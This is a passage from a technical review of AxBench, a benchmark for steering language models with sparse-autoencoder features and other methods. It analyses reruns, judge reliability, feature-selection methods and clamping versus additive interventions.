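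This accounts reasonably well for DiffMean's lead over the probe, but it doesn't explain why ReFT-r1, which also steers with one direction and detects no better, scored more than twice as high as DiffMean. The obvious difference is that ReFT-r1 trains its direction on the effect it has on replies, but this can't explain the gap on its own, because the supervised steering vector is trained that way too and came last. Either the details of ReFT-r1's training matter a great deal, or AxBench's range of strengths suited the supervised vector particularly badly, and the average scores aren't enough to tell which.

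### What the choice of concepts leaves open

Every concept in AxBench is the label of an SAE feature, so the benchmark measures how well a feature steers once someone has found one with the right label, not how often a dictionary has a feature for what a user wants. Someone who wants sarcastic replies, or replies that avoid a particular piece of jargon, may find no suitable feature in a dictionary. With DiffMean, they would only need to write examples. Jørgensen and Hansen note that an SAE's features are not guaranteed to be exhaustive, so SAEs could fall further behind on a benchmark that started from users' requests.

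AxBench's use of Neuronpedia labels as concepts could also favor SAEs, because people mostly ask for plainer things than "numerical references or identifiers". Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, such as "baseball". Prompting on Gemma-2-9B scored higher with these tags than with Neuronpedia labels, and they suggest that the model understood the tags better. AxBench's odd concepts may therefore have lowered scores for methods other than the SAE. SAE steering also improved, but Jørgensen and Hansen had changed how they selected features too, so the concepts alone can't be credited for that improvement.

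Label errors count only against the SAE, and a rough calculation shows how much they could explain. Suppose that some share of the labels are so misleading that steering with those features always scores 0. If that share were 31%, the remaining features would average 0.239, the same as DiffMean. For them to average 0.894, the same as prompting, about 82% of the labels would have to be useless. Bad labels could plausibly account for the whole gap between SAE features and DiffMean, then, but they would have to be astonishingly bad to account for the gap to prompting. (This treats the concepts with good labels as no easier or harder than the rest, which AxBench doesn't test.)

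On the 2B model, SAEs trained on the base model steer the instruction-tuned one, but this mismatch looks less important. The 9B model's SAEs were trained on its instruction-tuned version, so if the mismatch did serious harm, the SAE should trail DiffMean by more on the 2B model. The gap is about 0.074 on both. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two models differ in other ways that could mask an effect.

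SAE-A was AxBench's only attempt to find better features than those the labels pointed to, and it searched for features that better detect a concept. Its failure doesn't show whether the dictionary lacks good steering features for most concepts or has them but neither the labels nor the activations reveal them. When Arad and colleagues later selected features by their effect on the output, SAE scores rose well above those in the table.

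## How far the scores can be trusted

Better feature selection explains only part of that rise. Before applying their filter, Arad and colleagues repeated AxBench's SAE test on Gemma-2-9B with all 1,000 features for layers 20 and 31. Their average scores were 0.293 and 0.387, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 reported by Wu and colleagues.

At layer 31, the rerun raised the SAE score by 0.247, nearly fourteen times DiffMean's published lead of 0.018. At layer 20, it raised the score by 0.102, a little less than DiffMean's lead of 0.131. Arad and colleagues did not rerun DiffMean, which might have gained just as much, so the rerun doesn't show that SAE features are better. But the small published gap is hard to rely on, because changing the set-up raised the SAE score by more than the average gap between the two methods.

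Jørgensen and Hansen also reran the SAE test on 100 randomly chosen features, using their Neuronpedia labels, and say the published scores are largely consistent with their own. An average over 100 features is too imprecise to confirm those scores closely, but a value near 0.39 would have stood out.

| | AxBench | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
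| Instructions per concept | 10 from Alpaca-Eval | 10 from a set that matches the kind of concept | 20 from Alpaca-Eval |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini (the paper names both) |
| Scoring | Harmonic mean per reply, then average | Average per rating, then harmonic mean | As in AxBench |
| Choice of strength | Highest overall score | Most concept words relative to how unnatural the text is | Highest overall score |
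| Intervention | Adds the direction to the activations | Raises the feature and passes on the SAE's reconstruction | Clamps the feature and restores what the SAE failed to reconstruct |

### What chance can explain

Arad and colleagues offer two possible reasons for their higher scores: AxBench did not release its instructions, so they had to select their own, and a language model's ratings may be unstable. Either would make a repeated test come out differently. AxBench also generates its replies at temperature 1, which makes them vary by chance, and runs the judge at the same setting, so the same reply can get different ratings.

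AxBench's score for an individual feature is weak evidence because it is very noisy with only five test replies per concept. Suppose a direction produces a usable reply one time in five. All five replies then fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and at least two succeed with probability 26%. Since a usable reply scores at least 1, the same direction could easily average 0 on one run and 0.4 or more on the next.

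The average over 500 concepts is far steadier. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, the averages for different concepts had a standard deviation of about 0.24. If AxBench's results vary by a similar amount, a method's average at one site has a standard error of 0.24/√500, or about 0.011, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.015. (Treating every reply as independent would give 0.012, which is slightly too low because replies about the same concept tend to succeed or fail together.) The increases in the rerun are about 7 and 16 times the 0.015 standard error, so chance variation in the instructions or ratings can't explain them, and something in the set-up must have changed the scores systematically.

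AxBench uses five instructions to choose the steering factor, which causes a different kind of error that doesn't average out. If a direction works on one reply in ten at its best factor, there is a 59% chance that all five selection replies at that factor score zero. AxBench may then choose a worse factor. This lowers the average score for every vector but not for prompting, which has no factor to choose.

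*From Input to Output* (2026), which tests ways of interpreting and steering with SAE features, applied two selection rules to the same replies from Gemma-2-2B. AxBench's rule led to an average score of 0.140 on the test instructions, and the rule from Arad and colleagues led to 0.105, a quarter less. Still, a shortage of selection instructions is probably not the main reason for AxBench's low SAE scores. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions per feature, with repeated cross-validation, and their random features did about as badly.

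### What differed in the set-up

The order of averaging probably contributed a good deal to the higher scores, although Arad and colleagues don't list it among their explanations. Suppose four replies ignore the concept, with ratings of (0, 2, 2) for concept, instruction and fluency, and the fifth mentions it awkwardly, for (1, 2, 2). AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply, which gives four zeros and a 1.5, and then averages these to get 0.3. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the five replies, which gives (0.2, 2, 2), and then take the harmonic mean, which is 0.5. Averaging first can never lower a score, because the harmonic mean is concave, but it can raise one a lot. In the earlier example, it turned two scores of 0 into a 1.2.

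Arad and colleagues probably also used easier instructions than AxBench. They paired mathematical concepts with questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and programming concepts with instructions from Alpaca-Eval. They paired concepts from ordinary text with instructions from Dolly, a general collection of requests. AxBench uses Alpaca-Eval instructions for every concept. A model that answers a maths problem will use numbers anyway, so a feature labelled "numerical references" can get credit for them even if steering with it has no effect.

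The change of judge could have raised or lowered the scores. Arad and colleagues report no GPT-4o mini ratings of the same replies, so the effect of changing the judge can't be separated from the effects of the other changes. A judge that raised all scores equally would not readily explain why the SAE did better at layer 20 in AxBench but at layer 31 in the rerun.

Two other differences should have lowered the scores, if anything. Arad and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves out whatever the SAE fails to capture. They also chose steering strengths with the rule that did worse in *From Input to Output*, though that comparison used the smaller model.

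Jørgensen and Hansen's rerun changed the intervention, the layers and the number of instructions, but kept AxBench's order of averaging, its source of instructions and a judge from the same company. Its scores were close to the published ones, so the most likely causes of the higher scores are the averaging, the easier instructions and the judge, in some combination.

Even small changes to AxBench's procedure matter at layer 31. When Wu and colleagues recomputed the maximum activations that set the scale for steering strengths, the SAE's score fell from 0.191 to 0.163 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.128 at layer 31. The drop at layer 31 is two thirds as large as DiffMean's lead over the SAE at that layer.

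The leaderboard on Wu and colleagues' code page lists the filtered SAE scores from Arad and colleagues next to AxBench's original results, even though the two sets of scores come from different judging set-ups.

### How well the judge agrees with people

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that Wu and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings. Five people each rated 30 steered replies from six methods on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. By this measure the judge is about as good as another human rater, but the human raters didn't agree very closely.

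The check is also small. If everyone rated the same 30 replies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.58 is roughly 0.28 to 0.78. If those replies were split evenly between methods, there would be only five per method, far too few to detect whether the judge favours one method.

*MetaSteer* (2026), which proposes a different steering method, reports somewhat better agreement. One postgraduate student and GPT-4o mini rated 50 outputs, 25 of them from AxBench, and their intraclass correlation was about 0.70 (1 would be perfect agreement). The paper's version of this measure ignores any constant difference between raters, so it can't be used to detect a judge that is uniformly too strict.

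The judge, GPT-4o mini, may be too strict. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a trial with bachelor students in Denmark, who tended to be more generous than the judge on some ratings. They found no clear evidence that the judge was biased for or against particular methods, but caution that the sample was small.

They also print replies that got 0 for the concept even though it seems to be present. When they steered with a feature for ornithology and asked about Walt Disney, the model described a "mousey-looking bird" that had thrushes for parents and grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this biography 0 for the concept and 1 for each of the other ratings, so it scored 0 overall. With a concept rating of 2, it would have scored 1.2.

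Three of the four failures they single out did not affect the overall score. These were a house drawn out of the word "hypertrophy" for a feature about training, a tip calculation full of gold and silver medals, and a code sample with a comment in Spanish for the Spain feature. Each also got 0 for fluency or instruction, so its overall score would have been 0 whatever concept score the judge gave. The fourth, a sentence about a hungry horse for the cavalry feature, could have scored higher.

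*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the largest human study of the ratings, although its judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with AxBench's judging instructions. Twenty-three people rated 296 replies covering 10 AxBench concepts, without knowing which method had produced each reply. Of these replies, 94 had more than one rater. The study compared the paper's own method, three other steering methods including a mean-difference vector, and the unsteered model. It did not include SAE features or prompting.

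| Rating | Exact agreement between people | Rank correlation between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.55 |
| Instruction | 67.4% | 0.55 |
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.19 |

Human raters agreed least on the concept score, which most often decides whether a steered reply scores above zero. This is partly due to AxBench's wording, which requires "natural integration" for a 2. Raters gave lower scores when the concept didn't suit the request, even though steering is meant to force the concept in, so the researchers had to tell them to ignore the mismatch.

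People gave 77% of the replies full marks for fluency, while the judge gave 59% of them only a 1. Because the human ratings vary so little, a low correlation with the judge's scores is almost unavoidable.

The ratings look more reliable when averaged over many replies. People and the judge ranked all five conditions in the same order, and both gave the winning method 1.01. But one gave the runner-up 0.50 and the other gave it 0.66 for the same replies. This 0.16 gap is twice DiffMean's average lead over the SAE in AxBench. The judge can be trusted to find a large difference between methods, but when the difference is small, human raters might well rank the methods the other way.

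Random mistakes by the judge affect every method and mostly cancel out in a comparison, but systematic mistakes that favour some methods would not. *MetaSteer* notes that steering research often uses one model both to generate and to evaluate outputs, and AxBench has a version of this problem. GPT-4o mini writes the prompts for prompt steering and the example texts for DiffMean, then grades the replies. Both methods therefore push Gemma towards GPT-4o mini's interpretation of a concept, while an SAE feature is linked to that interpretation only by its label. The student trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for prompting and DiffMean as a result.

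### Which gaps are large enough

Prompting still leads when a different model is the judge. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* tested 50 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-9B, with Qwen as the judge and a one-sentence prompt that told the model to focus on the concept. Prompting scored 1.03, close to AxBench's 1.07. A mean-difference vector scored 0.48, well above AxBench's 0.32 at a neighbouring layer but less than half of prompting's score. Prompting also beat the mean-difference vector by a wide margin on the other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o mini neither wrote these prompts nor graded the replies, so its preferences can't explain prompting's lead here. SAE features trail prompting by about 0.8 at layer 20 and 0.7 at layer 31, even in the generous rerun by Arad and colleagues.

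In the same study, the unsteered model scored 0.17, evidently because some replies touch on a concept by accident or the judge mistakenly decides that they do. This casts doubt on differences near the bottom of AxBench's table, where SAE features average 0.165. The judges and concepts differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a score that low may come more from the model's ordinary replies than from steering.

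DiffMean's lead over SAE features is about eight standard errors at the earlier layer tested in each model, so repeating AxBench exactly should give the same winner. But the rerun's changed set-up raised the SAE's score at layer 20 of the 9B model by 0.102, most of the way to DiffMean's published score. Running both methods under the new conditions could shrink or widen the lead there.

At the later sites, the ranking of DiffMean and the SAE is uncertain even within AxBench. DiffMean leads by 0.027 and 0.018, each less than two standard errors. At layer 31 of the 9B model, its win rate against the SAE was 52.2%, where 50% would be a draw. To find out which method steers better there, someone would have to run both on the same new instructions, with several judges and more than five replies per concept.

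## Re-tests that choose features differently

Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatic feature labels they used. They thought such labels often favour token-level patterns and miss high-level abstractions, and suggested repeating the test once better labels existed. If they are right, AxBench may have steered the wrong features, in which case its scores reflect the quality of the labels more than that of the dictionary.

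Several groups have since chosen features in other ways and got much higher scores. They also changed which concepts counted towards the average, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

### Labels that describe only the input

*From Input to Output* gives an idea of how often a label based on a feature's input fails to describe its output. Its agent, DAFI, separately describes what activates a feature and which tokens become more probable when the feature is amplified, then tests and revises both descriptions. Among features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, 70.7% had an output that differed in meaning from their input. Some of these differences are mild, as in the paper's example of a feature that responds to cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Even then, a judge who looks for cats in the steered reply may not find any.

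*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, whose strongest activations came from passages where the model points out that it is an AI. The feature's label was accurate for ordinary activations but did not predict the effect of steering. Without steering, the model made such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity, and amplifying the feature should have preserved this behavior. At medium strength, the model instead took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

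### Input features and output features

At the language-processing conference EMNLP 2025, Arad and colleagues proposed a label-free way to find features that affect the output. They begin with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a feature's decoder direction, as if it were the final state of the residual stream, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens represent the feature.

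An input feature is one that responds to its own 20 tokens. To measure this, Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, find the token in each where the activation peaks, and compute

S_in = share of these peak tokens that are among the feature's 20

An output feature makes its 20 tokens more likely. Here the test is a single pass through the model on the neutral opening "In my experience,", with the feature raised by ten times the largest activation that any feature has on that text. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and compute

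P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P with the feature amplified − P without it

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

The rank term makes little difference in practice. At most 1,000 tokens can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is above 0.99 for any such token. The second P is usually close to zero on a neutral opening. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the model's next token is the feature's best-placed token, so a score of 0.1 means about a 10% chance.

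In one of the paper's examples, a feature in layer 8 points to forms of the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When the feature was amplified at medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher. At high strength, it continued with "school school school". It never favoured "primary" itself, but behaved as if it had just read that word and was predicting what comes next.

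A feature in layer 22 points to forms of "hair", and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At its best strength, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". (At too high a strength, it just repeated "hair".)

Few features score highly on both measures, and those that do may not steer well either. One such feature points to "contact" but made the model write about "lenses".

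Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, output scores were high and input scores were low. Both were low in between. AxBench's two sites in the 9B model, layers 20 and 31, fall in different zones because they are about halfway and three quarters of the way through its 42 layers.

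They then steered with the sampled features and counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random did not change the average. This result is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same tokens. A feature that makes "hair" likely after one opening will probably do so after others. AxBench is a more independent test, since its judge compares the reply with the feature's label and is not given the tokens.

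### Filtering AxBench's features

For that test, Arad and colleagues averaged the scores from their AxBench rerun on Gemma-2-9B over only those concepts whose feature passed a minimum output score.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The "2–3x improvement" in their abstract compares their results with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise above AxBench's score came from the rerun's other changes. This fits their finding about depth, because if most features at layer 31 already affect the output, a filter has fewer ineffective ones to remove.

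At layer 20 the scores don't rise steadily. Raising the minimum from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the mean score, so the features removed at that step had steered better on average than the ones that stayed. Perhaps only a few concepts remain at the stricter settings, which would make the 0.546 score imprecise.

A bigger problem is that the filter doesn't find a better feature for any concept. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, and the filter only keeps or drops that pair. The scores of those that remain don't change, so the average rises only because the filter removes low-scoring concepts. The averages for prompting, LoRA and DiffMean still cover all 500 concepts.

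Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts they dropped, but their average scores imply a minimum. At layer 20, the average was 0.293 before filtering and 0.546 for the concepts that passed the strictest filter. If a share q passed, those concepts contribute 0.546q to the unfiltered average. No concept can score below zero, so 0.546q cannot exceed 0.293. This means q is at most 0.54, and the filter removed at least 46% of the concepts. At layer 31 it removed at least 17%. The true shares are probably much higher, because the dropped concepts are unlikely to have all scored zero. If the dropped concepts at layer 20 averaged 0.2, the filter removed 73% of all concepts at that layer.

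Other methods would also benefit from leaving out their failures. DiffMean scored 0.322 at layer 20 in AxBench, and removing its worst 46% of concepts could raise that to as much as 0.60. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the output score, which has to predict the failures without seeing any steered replies.)

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split mean-difference vectors into component directions and kept only those that passed a filter, which included a steering test. Vectors picked at random from those that passed beat the mean-difference vector in five of seven comparisons, which is some direct evidence of how much a filter can help by itself.

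Arad and colleagues also state that filtered SAE features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. But this figure is the features' score of 0.546 divided by LoRA's 0.602, and LoRA was not the best method.

| Method at layer 20 | AxBench score | Filtered SAE as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.602 | 91% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 87% |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 70% |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 51% |

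At layer 31, the filtered features scored 0.470, above ReFT-r1's 0.401 but below LoRA's 0.580. The preprint's abstract describes them as "competitive with supervised methods", which became "matching the performance of existing supervised methods" in the conference version. The later wording is too strong, even ignoring the dropped concepts and the changes in judge, instructions and averaging.

The comparison with prompting is more informative. It favours the SAE, since at least 46% of the concepts were dropped and the rerun's set-up gave higher scores to begin with. Even so, SAE features scored only about half as high as prompting, so poor features don't come close to explaining the gap.

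*From Input to Output* later tested the output-score filter on 500 of AxBench's concept–feature pairs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and found no benefit. A filter that used DAFI's interpretations scored 23.2% higher than keeping every pair and 30.5% higher than the output-score filter, so the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter. Layer 20 is late in this 26-layer model, so most features there may already affect the output, as at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The two studies also differ in other ways in their procedure. Still, the filter's large gain at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B doesn't seem to hold in every setting.

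The output score may also have the bias that Wu and colleagues saw in the labels. It is higher for features that make one particular token likely straight after "In my experience,". A feature for hair can do this easily, but a feature for sarcasm or legal reasoning might change a whole paragraph without making any single next word much more likely, and the filter would then discard it.

### Selecting features by a change in confidence

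Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, select features without looking at particular tokens. Their measure, Δ Token Confidence, records how much amplifying a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. For a distribution p over next tokens, they define

C_k(p) = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k most probable tokens)

ΔC_k = C_k with the feature amplified − C_k without it

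They use the opening "From my experience,", amplify the feature by a factor of 10 and set k to 1, so only the top token counts. Suppose the model originally gives its top token a probability of 0.4. If amplifying a feature raises the top probability to 0.8, ΔC is −log 2, or about −0.69. If it lowers the top probability to 0.1, ΔC is log 4, or about 1.39. Features with a large positive or negative ΔC are candidates for steering.

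To test this, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, and took 100 labelled features from each SAE. Their scoring follows AxBench, but with six steering strengths instead of 14.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
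| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

They report that Δ Token Confidence improves on the output score by an average of 52.52%, but the gains in the table average 30%. The larger figure seems to come from subtracting one method's percentage gain from the other's. On Gemma-2-2B, selecting features by output score raised the result by 75% and selecting them by Δ Token Confidence raised it by 147%, a difference of 71 percentage points after rounding. The differences for the other two models are 63 and 24 points, and the three average about 53.

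For each SAE, Wang and colleagues rank features by ΔC and form candidate sets, some with only one to five features from one end of the ranking and others with a larger part of it. They score these sets on steering and keep the best one. The dropped concepts matter even more here than in the test by Arad and colleagues, since an SAE's final score may depend on fewer than five of its 100 concepts. For example, one of the concepts for Gemma-2-9B is gravitational lensing. If its feature is not in the chosen set, the higher score doesn't help someone who wants the model to talk about gravitational lensing.

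Keeping the best set can also raise the score by chance. If scores vary between concepts as much as in *Beyond Steering Vector*, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, then picking two features at random and keeping the one with the higher score adds about 0.14 on average. That alone would take Gemma-2-9B from 0.142 to about 0.28, almost the reported 0.289. Chance adds less when the sets are larger, but it adds more when the search covers more than two sets, as it does here. Wang and colleagues used sets of the same size for the output score, which makes the comparison between the two measures fairer. However, they describe searching for the best set only for their own measure, so part of its lead may come from the search.

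Both measures identify features that strongly affect the output, and such features plausibly steer better on average. But neither measure takes the concept into account. A feature could make the model much more certain of its next word, and score highly on ΔC, while pushing the output towards something unrelated to the label.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to Stack Exchange tags instead of relying on automatic labels. For each post, they compute the share of its tokens on which a feature is active. If this share is above a threshold τ, the feature counts as predicting the tag. They then compare the predictions with the actual tags, using a calibrated version of the F1 score, a standard measure of how well a classifier finds the right items without including wrong ones:

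F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP the number where it predicts a tag that isn't there, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag. With w = 1, this would be the ordinary F1 score, which depends on how common a tag is. The weight w corrects for that by scoring every tag as if it had the same frequency π₀, set to one post in a thousand. They try values of τ from 0.05 to 0.95 and keep the best result.

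False alarms count heavily when π₀ is low. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so w is about 10. One feature predicts the tag for 400 of the tagged posts and 50 untagged ones. Another predicts it for 700 tagged posts and 500 untagged ones, perhaps because it responds to sport in general.

| | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 correct, 50 false alarms | 0.55 | 0.42 |
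| 700 correct, 500 false alarms | 0.64 | 0.21 |

The calibrated score ranks the specific feature higher than the broad one, and the ordinary score does the reverse. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their method works much better with a low π₀. They suspect this is because people leave out tags for side topics. A post about applying for a PhD might mention Europe without a tag for it, and a strict measure concentrates on posts where the topic dominates.

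They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best tag-feature pairs from each forum. They used eleven forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, and steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. They had tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fair test of whether it worked elsewhere.

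Steering improved at both layers. For several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. In one of the better replies, a model steered with an alcohol feature was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly, which earned an overall score of 1.5. When steered with a China feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City. That reply got full marks for the concept and 0 for following the instruction.

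The second reply seems closer to the general problem. On the concept rating alone, the selected features scored almost as high as prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. With well-chosen features, the main difficulty was keeping the rest of the reply intact, rather than getting the concept into it.

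The features may have matched LoRA only because they were tested on easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen ran prompting and SAE steering themselves but took the other methods' scores from AxBench, where LoRA had to learn odder concepts. The tags are probably easier than AxBench's labels, and prompting also scored higher on them. LoRA might also have done better on a tag like baseball.

Tuning the strength for each feature can't explain the improvement, since AxBench did that too. Jørgensen and Hansen's ablations give some evidence that selection matters. Their selected features steered better than random ones when both used the original Neuronpedia labels, so easier concept names can't account for the whole gain. But features that match a Stack Exchange topic probably also have more ordinary Neuronpedia labels, so easier concepts could still explain part of the difference.

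Jørgensen and Hansen also left out the output score, and performance fell only modestly. This surprised them, because the rest of the method selects features only by what activates them, without testing their effect on the output. The result is also hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' view that activations have little predictive power for finding good steering features. The disagreement may be partly about how closely a feature's activations must match the target concept. Arad and colleagues compared activations with 20 tokens, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that follow a whole topic across many posts and kept only the closest matches.

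Jørgensen and Hansen also applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, using a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope, but did not manage to steer that model well.

### Good features and given concepts

SAE-A, the AxBench variant that picks features by how well they separate labelled texts, also relied on activations and gained nothing from it. It differs from Jørgensen and Hansen's method in its measure, its texts and how it matches concepts to features. SAE-A has to return a feature for each concept it is given, however poor the best match is. Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the tags and features for a forum and keep the 50 pairs that fit best. If the dictionary has no good feature for "umpires", SAE-A steers with a bad one and gets a low score, while their method leaves umpires out.

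The same goes for the other two selectors. They show that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, and that one can find many of them without first steering with every feature. This is useful to a researcher exploring what a model can be made to do. Computing an output score takes about six seconds on one graphics processor, so scoring a dictionary of 16,000 features would take a little over a day, and the researcher could then concentrate on the promising ones.

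Filtering features is less useful to someone who already has a concept in mind. If the feature labelled "gravitational lensing" fails the filter, this person needs to know whether another feature would work, and neither Arad and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tried a replacement. Testing this would require fixing a list of concepts in advance, searching the whole dictionary for the feature whose effect on the output best fits each one, and counting every concept without a usable feature as a failure. DiffMean, LoRA and prompting would also have to be run on the same list. Under this scoring, the filter used by Arad and colleagues could not raise the SAE's average, because each dropped concept would score zero instead of whatever its feature had achieved.

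## Tests that change the strength and form of the intervention

Even a well-chosen feature steers badly if the intervention is too weak, too strong or of the wrong kind. AxBench searches for a good strength for each concept, but its main experiments only add the feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues instead clamped the features that had striking effects on Claude 3 Sonnet. In an AxBench ablation, clamping roughly halved the SAE's score, but it helped in a later experiment that steered a Llama model towards the Eiffel Tower.

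### What clamping does

Let d be a feature's decoder direction, f its current activation, m its recorded maximum and s the steering factor. Addition changes the activation vector h to

h + s·m·d

Clamping passes h through the SAE, replaces the feature's activation with s·m, and decodes the result. If x̂ is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction of h, this gives

x̂ + (s·m − f)d + (h − x̂)

The last term is the reconstruction error, which is whatever the SAE failed to capture. Adding it back matters because the model would otherwise lose that information at every token, even if the feature's value didn't change. It also simplifies the formula, since the two x̂ terms cancel:

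h + (s·m − f)d

Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that varies from token to token. It adds less where the feature is already active, and the same amount as fixed-strength addition where the feature is off.

In the two-number stream, the bridge feature had an activation of 0 at (2, 5) and 3 at (6, 3). Suppose its decoder direction is (1, 0) and the target is 3. Addition moves these states to (5, 5) and (9, 3). Clamping also moves the first to (5, 5), but leaves the second unchanged because its activation is already 3. With a target of 2, clamping would move the second state to (5, 3), so the model would represent the bridge less strongly than without steering. Wu and colleagues also tested minimum clamping, which never lowers a feature's activation.

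Other researchers use "clamping" for different operations. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) passes the edited reconstruction to the next part of the model without adding back the reconstruction error. One operation in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes a feature only where it is already active. This suits suppressing knowledge, but it couldn't bring the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about wooden tables. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives a version without an SAE that removes the component of h along a direction u and adds a fixed vector αv.

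| Operation | What it adds to h |
|---|---|
| Addition | s·m·d |
| Clamping, error added back | (s·m − f)d |
| Minimum clamping | (s·m − f)d if f is below the target, otherwise nothing |
| Clamping without the error | (s·m − f)d − (h − x̂) |
| Clamping active features only | (s·m − f)d if f is above zero, otherwise nothing |
| Clamping a direction | αv − (u·h)u |

### AxBench's ablation

Wu and colleagues tested clamping, with the reconstruction error added back, on all 500 concepts at each site. For steering by addition, they also recomputed the maximum activations from AxBench's own texts instead of using Neuronpedia's figures.

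| SAE intervention | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Addition, recomputed maximum | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| Minimum clamping | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |

Clamping did worst on the smaller model, where its scores were 36% and 40% of addition's. On Gemma-2-9B, its scores were 66% of addition's at layer 20 and 86% at layer 31. The difference at layer 31 was 0.020, a little more than one standard error, and clamping's win rate against addition there was 49.2%.

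The large loss on Gemma-2-2B is hard to explain from the formula. Clamping differs from addition only at tokens where the feature is already active. The layers below the intervention run normally, so only the text itself can activate the feature. AxBench's instructions are unrelated to the concept, so the two methods should behave identically until the concept appears in the reply.

One possible cause is that the SAEs were trained on the base model but applied to the instruction-tuned 2B model. Addition uses only the decoder, while clamping also uses the encoder to measure f, so a poorly fitting encoder would hurt clamping more. Another possible cause is that four of the 14 clamping factors, which range from 0.4 to 100, are 20 or higher, which is probably far too strong for most features.

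Wu and colleagues also report that, oddly, small factors had much the same effect as large ones, raising the concept rating and lowering the instruction rating. A small factor should leave the model almost unchanged if the feature is inactive. Their printed formula computes f as a plain dot product, without the SAE's constant or threshold. If the code did the same, f would rarely be zero, and clamping would disturb nearly every token even with a small target. The omission may only be shorthand, but such an error in the code would fit the trend.

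### The Eiffel Tower experiment

The Eiffel Tower experiment was an attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The experimenters searched Neuronpedia for features that activated most strongly on texts clearly about the tower. They found one in layer 15 of the model's 32 layers, with a recorded maximum activation of 4.77.

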